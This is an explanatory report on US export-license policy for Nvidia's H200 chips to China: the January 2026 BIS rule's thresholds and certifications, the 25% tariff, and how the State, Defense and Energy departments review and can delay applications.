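# The State Department's Push for Tougher Conditions on Nvidia H200 Licenses for China

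## The chip, the license and the decision to allow sales

In December 2025 President Donald Trump said that Nvidia, the dominant American AI chip company, could sell its H200 chip to approved customers in China. Each sale still needed an export license, and two months later no license was in use. The Financial Times reported on February 3, 2026 that the Commerce Department had completed its analysis, but the State Department was pushing for restrictions to make it harder for China to use the chips to undermine US national security. Reuters relayed this account in *Nvidia AI chip sales to China stalled by US security review* but could not immediately verify it. Three weeks later a Commerce Department official told Congress that Nvidia had not yet sold any H200s to China, according to Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026).

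### The H200

The H200 is a graphics processing unit (GPU), a chip that performs many simple calculations at the same time. Companies link thousands of them in data centers to train AI models and then for inference, which means running the trained models. Calculating speed usually limits training, while inference is more often limited by memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can move data in and out of its memory. The H200 has the same processor as its predecessor, the H100, but more memory and higher bandwidth. NVIDIA lists 141 gigabytes of memory, nearly double the H100's, and a bandwidth of 4.8 terabytes per second, 1.4 times the H100's.

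The H200, which dates from 2024, was the best chip in Nvidia's Hopper generation. By late 2025, Nvidia was selling the next generation, Blackwell, and preparing another, Rubin. The H200 was by then roughly 18 months behind the company's best chips, according to an estimate in eNCA's *US allows Nvidia to send advanced AI chips to China with restrictions*.

How much that lag matters depends on the work. *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025), a study the think tank Institute for Progress published the day before Trump's announcement, estimated that clusters of Blackwell chips had a 1.5-fold advantage in training. For many kinds of inference it found near parity, with an advantage of up to fivefold on the tasks that suit Blackwell best. Nvidia had advertised a thirtyfold gain in inference, but by the institute's analysis that figure compares a best case for Blackwell with a worst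 case for Hopper and leaves out the older chip's lower price. Hopper chips were not obsolete. In December 2025 they supplied most of the computing power in 18 of the 20 most powerful GPU clusters on public record.

Chinese AI companies could not buy a domestic chip as good as the H200. The export rules measure a chip's computing power by its total processing performance (TPP), which is the number of operations it performs per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of each operation. The H200 performs about 1,980 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so its TPP is about 15,840. Reuters' *How Nvidia's H200 Stacks Up Against Chinese AI Chips and Blackwell* (2025) gives the figures for competing chips in the Chinese market.

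| Chip | Maker | TPP |
|---|---|---|
| H20 | Nvidia (a weaker chip for the Chinese market) | 2,368 |
| Siyuan 590 | Cambricon | 4,493 |
| Ascend 910B | Huawei | 5,120 |
| Ascend 910C | Huawei | 12,032 |
| H200 | Nvidia | 15,840 |

On this measure the H200 had 6.7 times the power of the H20 and about a third more than the 910C, Huawei's best chip. The lead over Huawei was larger in practice. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, McGuire's analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, cites researchers at the Chinese AI company DeepSeek who concluded that the 910C performs only 60% as well as the H100. Huawei also could not make enough chips. McGuire calculated that even if it produced 800,000 in 2025, double the highest public estimates, its output would be about 5% of Nvidia's in computing power. DeepSeek has repeatedly said that access to computing power is its biggest constraint.

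Software gave Chinese buyers another reason to want Nvidia's chips. Developers had long built their AI models on CUDA, Nvidia's software platform, and switching to Chinese chips would force them to rewrite code at considerable cost. Reuters found that Chinese internet companies preferred even the H20, the weakest chip in the table, to domestic chips with twice its computing power.

### Export licenses and the agency that issues them

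US law treats advanced chips as dual-use items, which have both civilian and military applications. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gives the president authority to regulate exports of such items, and the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the controls. BIS keeps a list of controlled goods and technology and decides which need a license based on the reason for the control and the destination country, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026).

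An export license is the government's permission to send a controlled item to a named buyer abroad. It usually carries conditions, which are duties or limits such as a cap on quantity or a rule on who may use the chips. Officials at the Bureau of Industry and Security review an application by weighing the item, its intended use, the reliability of each party to the sale and any relevant intelligence.

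The license requirement for AI chips bound for China dates from October 2022, when the Biden administration moved to stop exports of Nvidia's A100 and more capable chips. Nvidia responded with weaker chips that fell just under the limits. BIS tightened the limits in 2023, in part by taking TPP into account, and Nvidia modified its chips again. The H20 was the latest of these modified chips, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025). The second Trump administration at first required a license for the H20 as well, then in August 2025 approved H20 sales on terms that gave the US government 15% of the proceeds.

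Until January 2026, BIS reviewed H200 applications for China under a presumption of denial, meaning officials refused them unless there was a strong reason to approve. Some lawyers describe that standard as "effectively barring" exports, according to the Congressional Research Service. BIS then switched to case-by-case review, in which officials judge each application on its facts without that presumption.

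Case-by-case review does not guarantee an exporter a license. In March 2025 a BIS official told Export Compliance Daily (2025), about a similar change for space launch exports, "It's not an automatic approval." The official said the bureau would look at the specific transaction and ask, for instance, whether the technology could end up in a military program. Doubt about an application is enough for a refusal under a presumption of denial, but under case-by-case review it can lead instead to questions and bargaining over license conditions, which take time. When BIS moved the H200 to case-by-case review, it expected 100 more applications a year (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, 2026).

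### The announcement of December 8, 2025

In late November 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who oversees BIS, said the decision on the H200 was up to the president, according to Williams in *Trump Says U.S. Will Permit Nvidia H200 Exports to China*. Lutnick has remained in office since. A year later, he was due to answer senators' questions about the sales, according to Scripps News' *Nvidia chip sales to China put commerce secretary under Senate scrutiny* (2026).

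Trump announced his decision on December 8 on his social media platform, Truth Social. Nvidia could ship the H200 to approved customers in China and other countries, and "25% will be paid to the United States of America", as quoted by DW. Trump had told China's leader, Xi Jinping, and said Xi "responded positively". The Commerce Department was settling the details and would take the same approach to other American chipmakers, including AMD and Intel. The permission did not extend to Nvidia's Blackwell or Rubin chips.

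The post left out most of what an export license contains. Trump named no buyers and gave no number of chips or terms, only the assurance that exports would go ahead "under conditions that allow for continued strong National Security", according to Reuters' *US to allow Nvidia H200 chip shipments to China, Trump says* (2025). Shipping H200s to China on the basis of the post alone would have been illegal, and the presumption of denial stayed in force until BIS published a new rule on January 15, 2026.

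News coverage tended to blur the difference between the president's announcement and the approval of licenses. Boak (2025), in *Trump says he’ll allow Nvidia to sell advanced chips to ‘approved customers’*, wrote of "the approval of the licenses" on the evening of the announcement, more than five weeks before the licensing policy changed. The January rule did not approve any sales either. It left each application to BIS and the reviewing departments of State, Defense and Energy, which is how the State Department came to have a say in a matter that the president appeared to have settled.

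Jeffrey Kessler, the Under Secretary of Commerce for Industry and Security, heads the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) and was responsible for turning the announcement into policy. He said in the bureau's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026) that sales "under controlled conditions" would strengthen "the American technology ecosystem".

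The administration collects the 25% payment as a tariff on imports because the Export Control Reform Act forbids any fee "in connection with" a license application and the Constitution forbids taxes on exports. Nvidia's chips are made in Taiwan and must pass through the United States for a security review on their way to China. The tariff is due when they enter the United States. The Congressional Research Service considers it debatable whether the law allows this. The president may use this tariff power to adjust imports that threaten national security, but his proclamation exempts many, if not all, of the chips that stay in the United States, which makes the tariff look like a charge for export licenses.

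### The case for selling and the case against

Administration officials saw the H200 as a compromise between selling China the Blackwell chip, which Trump had refused to do, and selling it no American chips, which they believed would help Huawei win Chinese customers, a person familiar with the matter told Reuters. They had considered a wide range of options, up to flooding the Chinese market with Nvidia chips to "overwhelm" Huawei, according to a Bloomberg report that Tom's Hardware summarized. The reasoning is largely that Chinese developers will keep writing for CUDA, Nvidia's software platform, as long as they can buy good Nvidia chips, and that Chinese AI will then depend on an American supplier that Washington can regulate. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has similarly argued that AI systems around the world should run on US technology.

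Critics reply that China would buy the chips and build up its own industry anyway. The Institute for Progress estimated that Chinese factories would make only 1–2% as many AI chips as American companies in 2026, far fewer than Chinese companies wanted. Huawei could therefore sell whatever it made, and each imported H200 would add to China's computing power without displacing a Chinese chip. The institute also expected Beijing to guarantee demand for domestic chips through procurement mandates and restrictions on foreign ones.

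These figures are strong evidence against the claim that withholding the H200 would let Huawei take over the Chinese market, since Huawei had too few chips to supply it. They are weaker evidence against the software argument, because developers who stay with CUDA remain tied to Nvidia however many chips Huawei sells. But sales can keep China dependent on Nvidia only if China is willing to buy, and its government was reluctant at best. It had told companies not to use US technology, and its regulators had already banned imports of the H20. McGuire thought the H20 ban was almost certainly a negotiating tactic to obtain better chips.

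The critics' larger fear was that the sales would erode the American lead in AI, which they attribute to computing power. The Institute for Progress estimated that, with no exports or smuggling, the United States would gain 21 to 49 times as much new AI computing power as China in 2026, and that unrestricted H200 sales would cut that advantage to between 1.2 and 6.7 times. McGuire calculated that three million H200s in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could otherwise produce until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. Both calculations assume very large sales. Three million was McGuire's assumption, and Trump had not named a quantity, so the size of the danger depended on limits that officials had yet to write.

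Others worried about the Chinese military. Eric Hirschhorn, a senior Commerce Department official under President Obama, told Reuters that it was "a terrible mistake to trade off national security for advantages in trade". Several Democratic senators called the decision a "colossal economic and national security failure". John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House committee on China, expected Beijing to use the chips for its armed forces and surveillance, and to copy the technology until it could do without Nvidia.

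Brian Mast, a Florida Republican and chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, took a position between the camps. At a hearing on January 14, 2026, he warned that China would probably overtake the United States in AI if Nvidia could sell there freely. But he defended the new rule against Democratic colleagues by pointing to its safeguards, which exclude military users and restrict remote access, the use of chips over a network without possessing them. Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia’s H200* describes the hearing. In November 2026, Mast used his powers under the Export Control Reform Act to publish information about Nvidia's and AMD's license applications for China, as recorded in the committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026).

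Mast's defense of the sales depended on the safeguards, and other speakers at the hearing doubted that the safeguards would work. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, was skeptical that the administration would pick the right customers. He pointed out that the Justice Department had just broken up a network that had smuggled, or tried to smuggle, at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips to China. Jim Costa, another Democrat, said that a ban on military use "rings hollow" in a country whose official strategy is to remove the barriers between commercial and military technology. Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security advisor in Trump's first term, testified that such a ban would be "very, very difficult, if not impossible, to enforce".

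## What an exporter must show to apply for a license

The rule that ended the presumption of denial for the H200 took effect on January 15, 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security issued it without asking for public comment, which the Export Control Reform Act permits. An application now gets case-by-case review if the chip falls below two technical thresholds and the exporter makes nine certifications about supply, buyers, users and testing. Applications that do not meet these conditions still face the presumption of denial.

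The rule lets an exporter apply without the certification if the exporter commits to submitting it before the chips leave the country. Officials may therefore have to decide on a license before they have seen all the evidence.

BIS expected 100 additional applications a year and estimated that they would take 28.3 hours of paperwork in total, or 17 minutes each. Exporters' lawyers expected far more work. The law firm Morgan Lewis, in *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026), warned that "the compliance bar is set very high".

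The new policy covers only chips shipped directly from the United States to users in China or Macau. BIS kept the presumption of denial for chips that reach China from a third country and for sales to Chinese-owned companies elsewhere, such as a subsidiary in Singapore. Nvidia must therefore bring its Taiwanese-made chips to the United States first.

### The two thresholds

A chip qualifies if its TPP is below 21,000 and its total DRAM bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes per second. DRAM is the memory that holds the data a chip is working on.

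TPP counts only a chip's speed without sparsity, a technique that lets many AI chips skip zeros in the data. This definition appears in the White House's *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (2026), the tariff proclamation that accompanied the rule. Manufacturers often advertise the speed with sparsity, which is twice as high. NVIDIA lists 3,958 trillion 8-bit operations per second for the H200 with sparsity, so the figure that counts is 1,979 trillion. AMD lists 2,614.9 trillion without sparsity for the MI325X, a competing chip. Multiplying each chip's speed without sparsity by eight bits gives its TPP.

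| | TPP | Total DRAM bandwidth (GB/s) |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | below 21,000 | below 6,500 |
| Nvidia H200 | 1,979 × 8 = 15,832 | 4,800 |
| AMD MI325X | 2,614.9 × 8 = 20,919 | 6,000 |

Both chips qualify, but AMD's MI325X is only 0.4% below the TPP threshold, while the H200 could be almost a third faster and still pass. BIS seems to have set the threshold to fit AMD's chip.

BIS also limited the policy to chips that were commercially available in the United States when it published the rule. A manufacturer therefore cannot design a new chip for China that falls just under the thresholds, as Nvidia did under earlier rules.

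### Supply for American customers

The exporter must report how many units of the chip it has shipped to commercial customers for use in the United States. It must also give the chip's specifications and explain any changes to them since launch.

The exporter must certify, with supporting data, that it will not fill Chinese orders if doing so would delay any existing or new order from an American customer, allowing for normal lead times. The promise covers all of the exporter's advanced chips, so an H200 sale that delayed an American order for Blackwell chips would break it. The exporter must also certify that production for China will not take capacity at foundries, which make chips to other companies' designs, away from similar or more advanced chips for American users.

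Applied literally, these terms could block most sales. The H200 uses the same manufacturing process and advanced packaging as the Blackwell chips, according to *Unpacking the H200 Export Policy* (2026), from the think tank CNAS. The Taiwanese foundry TSMC makes both, and its chief executive had said that its advanced capacity was "about three times short" of demand. SK Hynix, which controls roughly 60% of the market for the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, had sold out through 2026. *The New AI Chip Export Policy to China*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, concluded that applying the rule faithfully would probably stop most or all exports. That conclusion is less convincing for chips already in stock, because selling them requires no new capacity.

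BIS would also struggle to check the exporter's claims. An American customer whose order arrives late can complain, but would have to show that exports to China caused the delay. Foundries have no incentive to reveal how they allocate production, as the think tank IAPS noted in *New BIS Licensing Policy for H200s*.

### The 50% limit

Exports of a chip to China and Macau may not exceed 50% of the amount shipped to American customers for use in the United States, measured by combined TPP. Every H200 has the same TPP (15,832), so if Nvidia had shipped 100,000 H200s to those American customers, the limit for China and Macau would be 50,000.

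In the preamble to the rule, BIS expressed the limit as a share of the product shipped, which suggests a count of units, but the regulation itself uses aggregate TPP. The two methods give the same result for a single chip model, because every unit has the same TPP. They would differ only if officials let an exporter pool several models under one limit. The exporter could then fill a unit quota with its most powerful chips, which a limit on aggregate TPP would prevent. The regulation compares exports with American shipments of "the same advanced computing commodities", so officials probably would not allow pooling.

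It matters more whether the limit applies to each license or to all exports together. Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026) describes it as a limit on chips exported "under the license". The regulation does not contain those words, and the preamble refers to "aggregate shipments", so an overall limit is the more natural reading. Under that reading, the license for 30,000 H200s in the example above would leave 20,000 for later licenses. If the limit applied to each license, every license could cover 50,000 chips and the total would have no ceiling.

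The limit was high from the beginning because the count of American shipments starts at the chip's launch. CNAS estimated that Nvidia had sold two million H200s, 85% of them to American customers, which would allow 850,000 for China. With AMD's MI325X included, the total was equivalent to about 890,000 H200s, more than twice the computing power CNAS expected Chinese factories to produce in 2026. The Council on Foreign Relations put the limit at around one million H200s because it assumed all two million had gone to American customers.

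Both figures are far below the three million H200s McGuire assumed before the rule existed. IAPS expected the limit to grow at first by about 150,000 chips a quarter, whereas CNAS expected little growth because American customers were switching to newer models. The H100 and several AMD chips also fall below the technical thresholds, and CNAS calculated that licenses for all eligible chips could bring the total to the equivalent of 2.3 million H200s. An application that exceeds the limit faces the presumption of denial, but officials can still approve it.

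### Who may use the chips

The exporter must confirm that the chips are not for a military or military-intelligence user or purpose, or for work on missiles or nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. No party to the sale may be on the Entity List (the bureau's list of restricted foreign organizations) or under certain financial sanctions. The exporter must also confirm that no restricted party or military user will get remote access to the chips.

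The Defense Department identifies Tencent, one of the most likely buyers, as a "Chinese Military Company", according to the Council on Foreign Relations. The certification does not refer to that designation, so the designation does not automatically exclude Tencent, but officials can consider it when they review an application.

Several certifications deal with remote access. The exporter must obtain a description of Know Your Customer (KYC) procedures from the ultimate consignee, the party in China that finally receives the chips, and submit it to BIS. KYC procedures are the checks a company uses to identify its customers and screen out prohibited ones.

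The exporter must also list any customers who will rent computing power on the chips and are located, or have a parent company, in China, Macau, Belarus, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia or Venezuela. For a Chinese cloud company, that could mean nearly all its customers. Morgan Lewis called the requirement a significant departure, since BIS had long held that remote access alone is not an export. The firm thought it might foreshadow a wider policy change. In November 2026, BIS issued another rule that requires a license for advanced chips in data centers that provide "significant" computing power to Chinese companies, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

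A further certification concerns the AI models that customers train on the chips. A model's weights are the numbers set during training, and anyone with a copy can run the model without the chips used to train it, so a Chinese military laboratory could benefit from H200s without using them. If the consignee or end user rents out computing power, the exporter must verify that this provider will not pass weights trained on the chips to users not named in the license, unless BIS agrees. The provider also must not give prohibited users remote access to algorithms trained on the chips.

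This restriction could prevent a cloud company from publishing the weights of its own models, a common practice among Chinese AI developers. It applies only where a company rents out computing power, so a developer that buys H200s solely for its own use could apparently publish its models without breaking this certification.

Finally, the exporter must describe the physical security at the consignee's site.

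### Laboratory testing and the 25% payment

An independent laboratory headquartered in the United States must test every shipment before export. No company from China or another country under a US arms embargo may control the laboratory, and it may have no financial interest in the sale apart from its fee. It can test a sample of its own choosing instead of every chip. It checks that the chips' computing power, memory capacity and data transfer rates do not exceed the figures in the application. BIS can disqualify a laboratory at any time, and exporters who rely on it then lose access to case-by-case review until they name another.

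In its press release, the Bureau of Industry and Security said the tests were meant to verify "performance and security", but the regulation covers only technical specifications. The tests would show whether a chip is more powerful than the license allows but would provide no information about the buyer.

Testing in the United States also lets the government collect its 25%. The tariff proclamation, which Trump signed on January 14, 2026, imposes a duty of 25% of a chip's import value. It took effect the next day, together with the licensing rule. The duty applies to chips with a TPP between 14,000 and 17,500 and a memory bandwidth between 4,500 and 5,000 gigabytes per second, a range that includes the H200. A second range, around a TPP of 21,000, includes the MI325X. The law firm White & Case explained in *President Trump orders narrowly targeted 25% Section 232 tariff* that the duty falls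 mainly on chips bound for China because of the exemptions for chips that stay in the United States.

The policy closes two obvious ways for exporters to avoid the payment. The United States normally refunds most of the duty on goods that a company imports and then exports, but the proclamation rules out such refunds. Companies can also hold goods duty-free in foreign-trade zones, which generally count as outside US customs territory. The licensing rule requires laboratories to test the chips inside that territory, so an exporter apparently cannot have them tested in a zone and then send them to China duty-free.

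The 25% duty on an H200 with an import value of $30,000 would be $7,500. IAPS estimated that the government could collect at most $6.75 billion, the duty on 900,000 such chips. The payment may differ from a quarter of Nvidia's sales revenue, because a chip's import value can differ from the price the Chinese customer pays. When Nvidia announced its first H200 license in February 2026, the terms included a US inspection and the duty, according to Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Gets US License for Small Amount of H200 Exports to China* (2026).

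The tariff does not cover every chip that qualifies for case-by-case review. The H100's memory bandwidth is too low. The H200 NVL, a slower version of the H200 for air-cooled servers, falls just below the tariff's range, with a TPP of 13,364 according to Nvidia's published figures. BIS could in principle license either chip without the government receiving 25%, although CNAS assumed that the administration would approve only chips that bring in the payment.

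### Terms the rule leaves open

BIS defined the chips and the laboratories in detail but set few standards for the buyers. The preamble calls for "rigorous" know-your-customer (KYC) procedures, but the regulation omits that word and requires only a description of the procedures. Neither text specifies what documents a cloud company must collect from its customers, how far it must trace their ownership, or who checks that it follows its own procedures.

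| Subject | What the exporter provides | What the rule leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Foundry capacity | A certification with supporting data | What data are sufficient |
| KYC | A description of the consignee's procedures | Minimum standards and outside audits |
| Remote users | A list of intended users | Whether the consignee must report new customers later |
| Model weights | Verification that the company will not pass them on without permission | How officials would detect a transfer |
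| Physical security | A description of the measures | Minimum standards and inspections |

Officials can fill these gaps through license conditions, without a new rule. They could require a cloud company to check who owns its customers or to admit auditors. The government attempted this with the stricter KYC terms it proposed to Nvidia.

### The reliance on buyers' statements

Much of the information in an application comes from the Chinese buyer, who has reasons to leave things out. CNAS considered it unrealistic to expect companies such as Alibaba to screen and report their customers when this conflicted with the Chinese Communist Party's wishes, since Chinese law requires companies to assist the military and security services. Buyers can also conceal whom they are buying for. CNAS cited Sophgo, which Huawei probably used as a front to obtain nearly three million chips from TSMC.

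Even an honest buyer may have customers who work for the military. CNAS cited research by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology which found that nearly three-quarters of the organizations that had won several AI-related contracts from the Chinese military were civilian companies that reported no state ownership. Checking names against the Entity List would not necessarily identify such customers.

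BIS wrote that it would "routinely confirm" relevant parts of these certifications by any methods it considered appropriate. The Council on Foreign Relations objected that the Commerce Department would have great difficulty proving that a certification was knowingly false. But officials need that proof mainly to punish an exporter. They can refuse a license simply because they find the evidence unconvincing.

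Exporters also have a legal reason to investigate their customers. Under US export rules, an exporter who is aware of a high probability that a violation will occur is treated as knowing about it. Morgan Lewis therefore warned exporters that a buyer's written assurances would not protect them if other evidence suggested the assurances were false. The rule gives the US government some influence over what happens before a sale, because it can penalize Nvidia much more easily than a data center operator in China.

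Its influence is much weaker once the chips arrive. IAPS noted that the H200 has no "kill-switch" and that a buyer who receives hundreds of thousands of chips at once may not care about losing access to more. Smaller licenses would preserve some leverage because the buyer would need further approvals. Technology offers little help so far. Nvidia has developed software that can show which country a chip is operating in, but it appears to work only on Blackwell-class chips, according to *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026). Even if it worked on the H200, it could not distinguish a commercial data center in China from a military one nearby, because early versions locate a chip only to within a few hundred miles.

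The rule's protection therefore depends largely on how thoroughly officials examine applications before approving them. Three people with knowledge of the matter told The Information that Kessler, the head of BIS, pressed staff to speed up approvals of H200 sales (*U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*).

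## How State, Defense and Energy review an application

The departments of State, Defense and Energy already had a role in H200 licensing before the January 2026 rule, though news reports often credited the rule with bringing them in. In the rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) wrote only that "BIS and reviewing agencies" would decide on each application, without naming the agencies. The departments' authority to review any export license application comes from Executive Order 12981, *Administration of Export Controls*, which President Bill Clinton issued in 1995. In BIS's *Application Processing, Issuance, and Denial*, section 750.3 of the export regulations repeats that authority, and section 750.4 sets out the procedure and its deadlines.

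BIS had also begun referring H200 applications to the departments before the rule existed. A referral starts their 30-day review period. On December 18, 2025, ten days after Trump's announcement, Alper reported for Reuters in *US launches review of advanced Nvidia AI chip sales to China* that the Commerce Department had sent applications to all three. The presumption of denial still applied, and BIS had not yet published the nine certifications. An administration official promised that the review was "not some perfunctory box we are checking", according to a version of the story in Hong Kong's The Standard.

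If the officials disagree, the dispute first passes through three interagency bodies. It reaches the president only if the head of a department appeals to him in writing. Alper wrote that the decision would fall to Trump if the officials disagreed, which can happen only after these steps.

### The first 39 days

BIS registers an application by entering it in its electronic licensing system. BIS has 90 calendar days from that date to resolve the application or refer it to the president. If BIS cannot get a serious gap in an application corrected, it returns the application, and the 90 days start again when the exporter resubmits.

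Initial processing may take nine days. Officials check that the exporter has classified the item correctly and ask for any missing information. They can then approve the application, tell the exporter they intend to deny it, or refer it to other agencies. In principle BIS should decide without a referral whenever possible, and the departments can waive their review of types of application that do not concern them.

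BIS refers an application to all the agencies at once, along with its analysis and recommendations. It does this through USXPORTS, a classified Defense Department system, according to *Export Controls* (2025), a study by Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office. Each agency has 10 days to identify missing information. Within 30 days of the referral it must recommend approval, approval with conditions, or denial. An agency that recommends denial must give its reasons and cite a basis for them in both the statute and the regulations.

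Before making its recommendation, a department may consult four standing interagency groups, all chaired by State, on missile technology, nuclear exports, chemical and biological weapons, and remote-sensing satellites. None specializes in AI chips, although the three weapons groups can examine other items bound for a country or buyer that worries them. On an ordinary H200 application, State therefore makes one recommendation, as Defense and Energy do, and has no added authority as chair over the result.

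If the agencies agree, BIS records the decision and issues or denies the license. The regulation sets no separate deadline for this step, so if the agencies agreed by day 39, the application could stay at BIS for another 51 days without exceeding the 90-day limit.

### When the departments disagree

BIS must send an application to the Operating Committee whenever the reviewing agencies disagree about the outcome. A dispute over license conditions can be enough to trigger this, and GAO found that confusion about which conditions were permissible had sent additional cases to the committee. Appeals go to two higher bodies, the Advisory Committee on Export Policy and the Export Administration Review Board. The deadlines add up to 90 days.

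| Step | Days allowed | Running total | Who acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial processing and referral | 9 | 9 | BIS |
| Recommendations | 30 | 39 | Each reviewing agency |
| Operating Committee | 14 | 53 | The chair decides alone |
| Appeal | 5 | 58 | A Senate-confirmed official of any agency that disagrees |
| Advisory Committee on Export Policy | 11 | 69 | Members decide by majority vote |
| Appeal | 5 | 74 | The head of a dissenting agency |
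| Export Administration Review Board | 11 | 85 | Members decide by majority vote |
| Appeal to the president | 5 | 90 | The head of a dissenting agency |

The secretary of commerce appoints the chair of the Operating Committee, which includes representatives of Commerce, State, Defense and Energy. The applicant can present information in person at an open session. The chair considers the agencies' recommendations but does not have to follow the majority. BIS's page *Operating Committee (OC)* describes the 14 days as an average, but the regulation makes them a limit.

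Any agency that disagrees with the chair has five days to appeal to the Advisory Committee on Export Policy. A Senate-confirmed official, or someone properly acting in such a post, must submit the appeal in writing. An assistant secretary of commerce chairs the committee, and officials of similar rank represent the other departments. They may send deputies, who vote on their behalf.

The secretary of commerce chairs the Export Administration Review Board, and the other voting members are the secretaries of state, defense and energy. Only an acting or deputy head may take a secretary's place. The Joint Chiefs of Staff and the Central Intelligence Agency have seats at all three levels but no vote. The Defense Technology Security Administration argues Defense's position, according to its *Export Control Directorate RIO Division*.

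Clinton's order also gave a vote to the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, which became part of the State Department in 1999. That leaves four votes on each of the upper bodies. State needs two of the other three votes to win, and the order has no rule for a tie. If State stands alone, it will lose each vote, but it can appeal each loss.

BIS and the other agencies have 90 days to resolve an application or refer it to the president, who has no deadline for deciding it.

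### Silence and missed deadlines

If State, Defense or Energy gives no recommendation within 30 days, BIS treats that department as having no objection to whatever BIS decides. A department that recommends denial must give its reasons and cite their legal basis, or BIS treats it the same way.

The licensing procedure does not require State, Defense or Energy to certify that an export serves US national security. A department with doubts must put them in writing, with legal grounds, or lose its say in the decision. This weakens the objection McGuire made in The Standard when the referrals became known, that he could not "possibly fathom" how the four departments could certify such a thing.

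No similar rule applies to BIS. If BIS takes longer than 90 days, the exporter does not receive a license by default. The exporter can complain to officials or to Congress, but it cannot use Clinton's order to take BIS to court, because the order states that it creates no right to judicial review.

The 90-day limit comes from Clinton's order and the regulation, which the executive branch can change without a vote in Congress. The Export Control Reform Act, in the U.S. Code section *Administration of export controls*, requires "expeditious" licensing decisions but sets no deadline. It adds only a nonbinding "sense" of Congress that officials should follow the order's procedures and should generally finish within 30 days. Officials and critics still tend to call the 90-day limit statutory. BIS does so in its annual report, and the think tank CSIS has written that the act codified the order.

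### Days that do not count

The 90 days can take much longer than 90 days on the calendar, because several kinds of delay do not count toward the limit.

The delays that matter most for the H200 are those to which the applicant agrees. Under section 750.4, BIS may ask an applicant for more information or ask it to accept proposed conditions, and the review clock stops in the meantime. The regulation does not limit how long these pauses can last. The applicant has to consent to the delay, but it has good reason to do so, because refusing to discuss a condition risks a denial.

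A reviewing agency can also pause the count of days by asking for missing information, which BIS must then request from the applicant. The count resumes when the answer arrives. Clinton's order lets the agency ask again if the answer raises new questions.

Suppose State asks for information about a cloud company's customers, and Nvidia takes 20 days to obtain it from China. Later, Nvidia spends 40 days considering a condition on remote access. The regulation doesn't count either delay, so the application would be 150 days old on day 90 of the official count.

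Checks abroad can also stop the count. BIS rarely investigates a buyer before it issues a license, and it completed only 54 such checks worldwide in fiscal 2025. The time does not count if officials request the check within five days of deciding they need it, and then complete and report their analysis of the results within five days. Officials may also want a foreign government's assurance about how a buyer will use the goods. The secretary of state has 10 days to request it, but the foreign government has no deadline to reply.

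BIS can pause the count even after telling an applicant that it intends to deny a license. It must explain which changes, if any, would make it reconsider. The applicant has 20 days to respond, and the two sides can use the pause to negotiate.

### How one department can slow a license

None of the three departments can veto an application, but each can cause a long delay. If State alone recommended denial on day 39 and appealed every decision on the last permitted day, it could keep an application unresolved until day 90 and then put it before the president. That would add 51 days to a case on which Commerce, Defense and Energy agreed from the beginning.

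Reviewing officials told GAO that they had sometimes recommended denial to get more information, because BIS shares additional material once a case is in dispute. BIS keeps its reports on the reliability of foreign buyers on a separate classified site that few people at Defense and Energy can open, and Energy officials told GAO that they did not always know such a report existed. H200 decisions depend heavily on who the buyers are, so a department could have a legitimate reason to start a dispute even if it was willing to approve the sale.

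A department can slow a license more quietly by recommending approval with strict conditions, a less drastic step than recommending denial. If the other agencies reject the conditions, the case goes to the Operating Committee. If they accept them, BIS has to present them to the exporter, and the days the exporter spends considering them do not count toward the deadlines. The license is then delayed even though every department has recommended approval and nobody has missed a deadline. Responsibility for the delay is hard to assign because the department proposed the conditions, the exporter chose to negotiate, and BIS decided how long to let the negotiations continue.

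The rules also discourage departments from prolonging a dispute, since each appeal needs a more senior signature. To take the H200 dispute beyond the Advisory Committee, Secretary of State Marco Rubio would have had to sign an appeal personally. In the last appeal, the State Department would have had to ask Trump to overrule the Commerce Department on sales he had announced himself. The department had little chance of stopping the sales altogether, but a better chance of influencing their conditions, because Trump had promised to protect national security without specifying how.

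BIS writes the final text of a license, so a condition that a reviewing agency has won may not appear in it. Defense officials gave GAO seven examples of licenses from which BIS had removed conditions that the Operating Committee had agreed on. They discovered the removals only when they looked up old cases as precedents. BIS acknowledged removing conditions from five of the licenses. It said that the conditions in three of them repeated assurances the exporter had already given, and that those in the other two concerned items or uses outside the application. Officials at State and Energy also complained that BIS removed conditions without consulting them.

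Some of the deleted conditions may have been redundant. But a department that can't be sure its conditions will be kept has a reason to insist on precise wording and settle it before approval, which lengthens the review. Commerce accepted GAO's recommendation that BIS consult the other agencies before changing their conditions.

### Who reviews the applications at State

The regulation lists the subjects that mainly concern each department. State's are national security, nuclear nonproliferation, missile technology, regional stability, anti-terrorism, crime control and sanctions. Defense's are national security, regional stability and encryption, and Energy's is nuclear nonproliferation.

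BIS put its licensing policy for the H200 in the regional stability section of the export regulations, so the chip clearly falls within the interests of State and Defense. Energy's link to it is less direct. Each department may review any application, including those outside the usual interests given in these lists.

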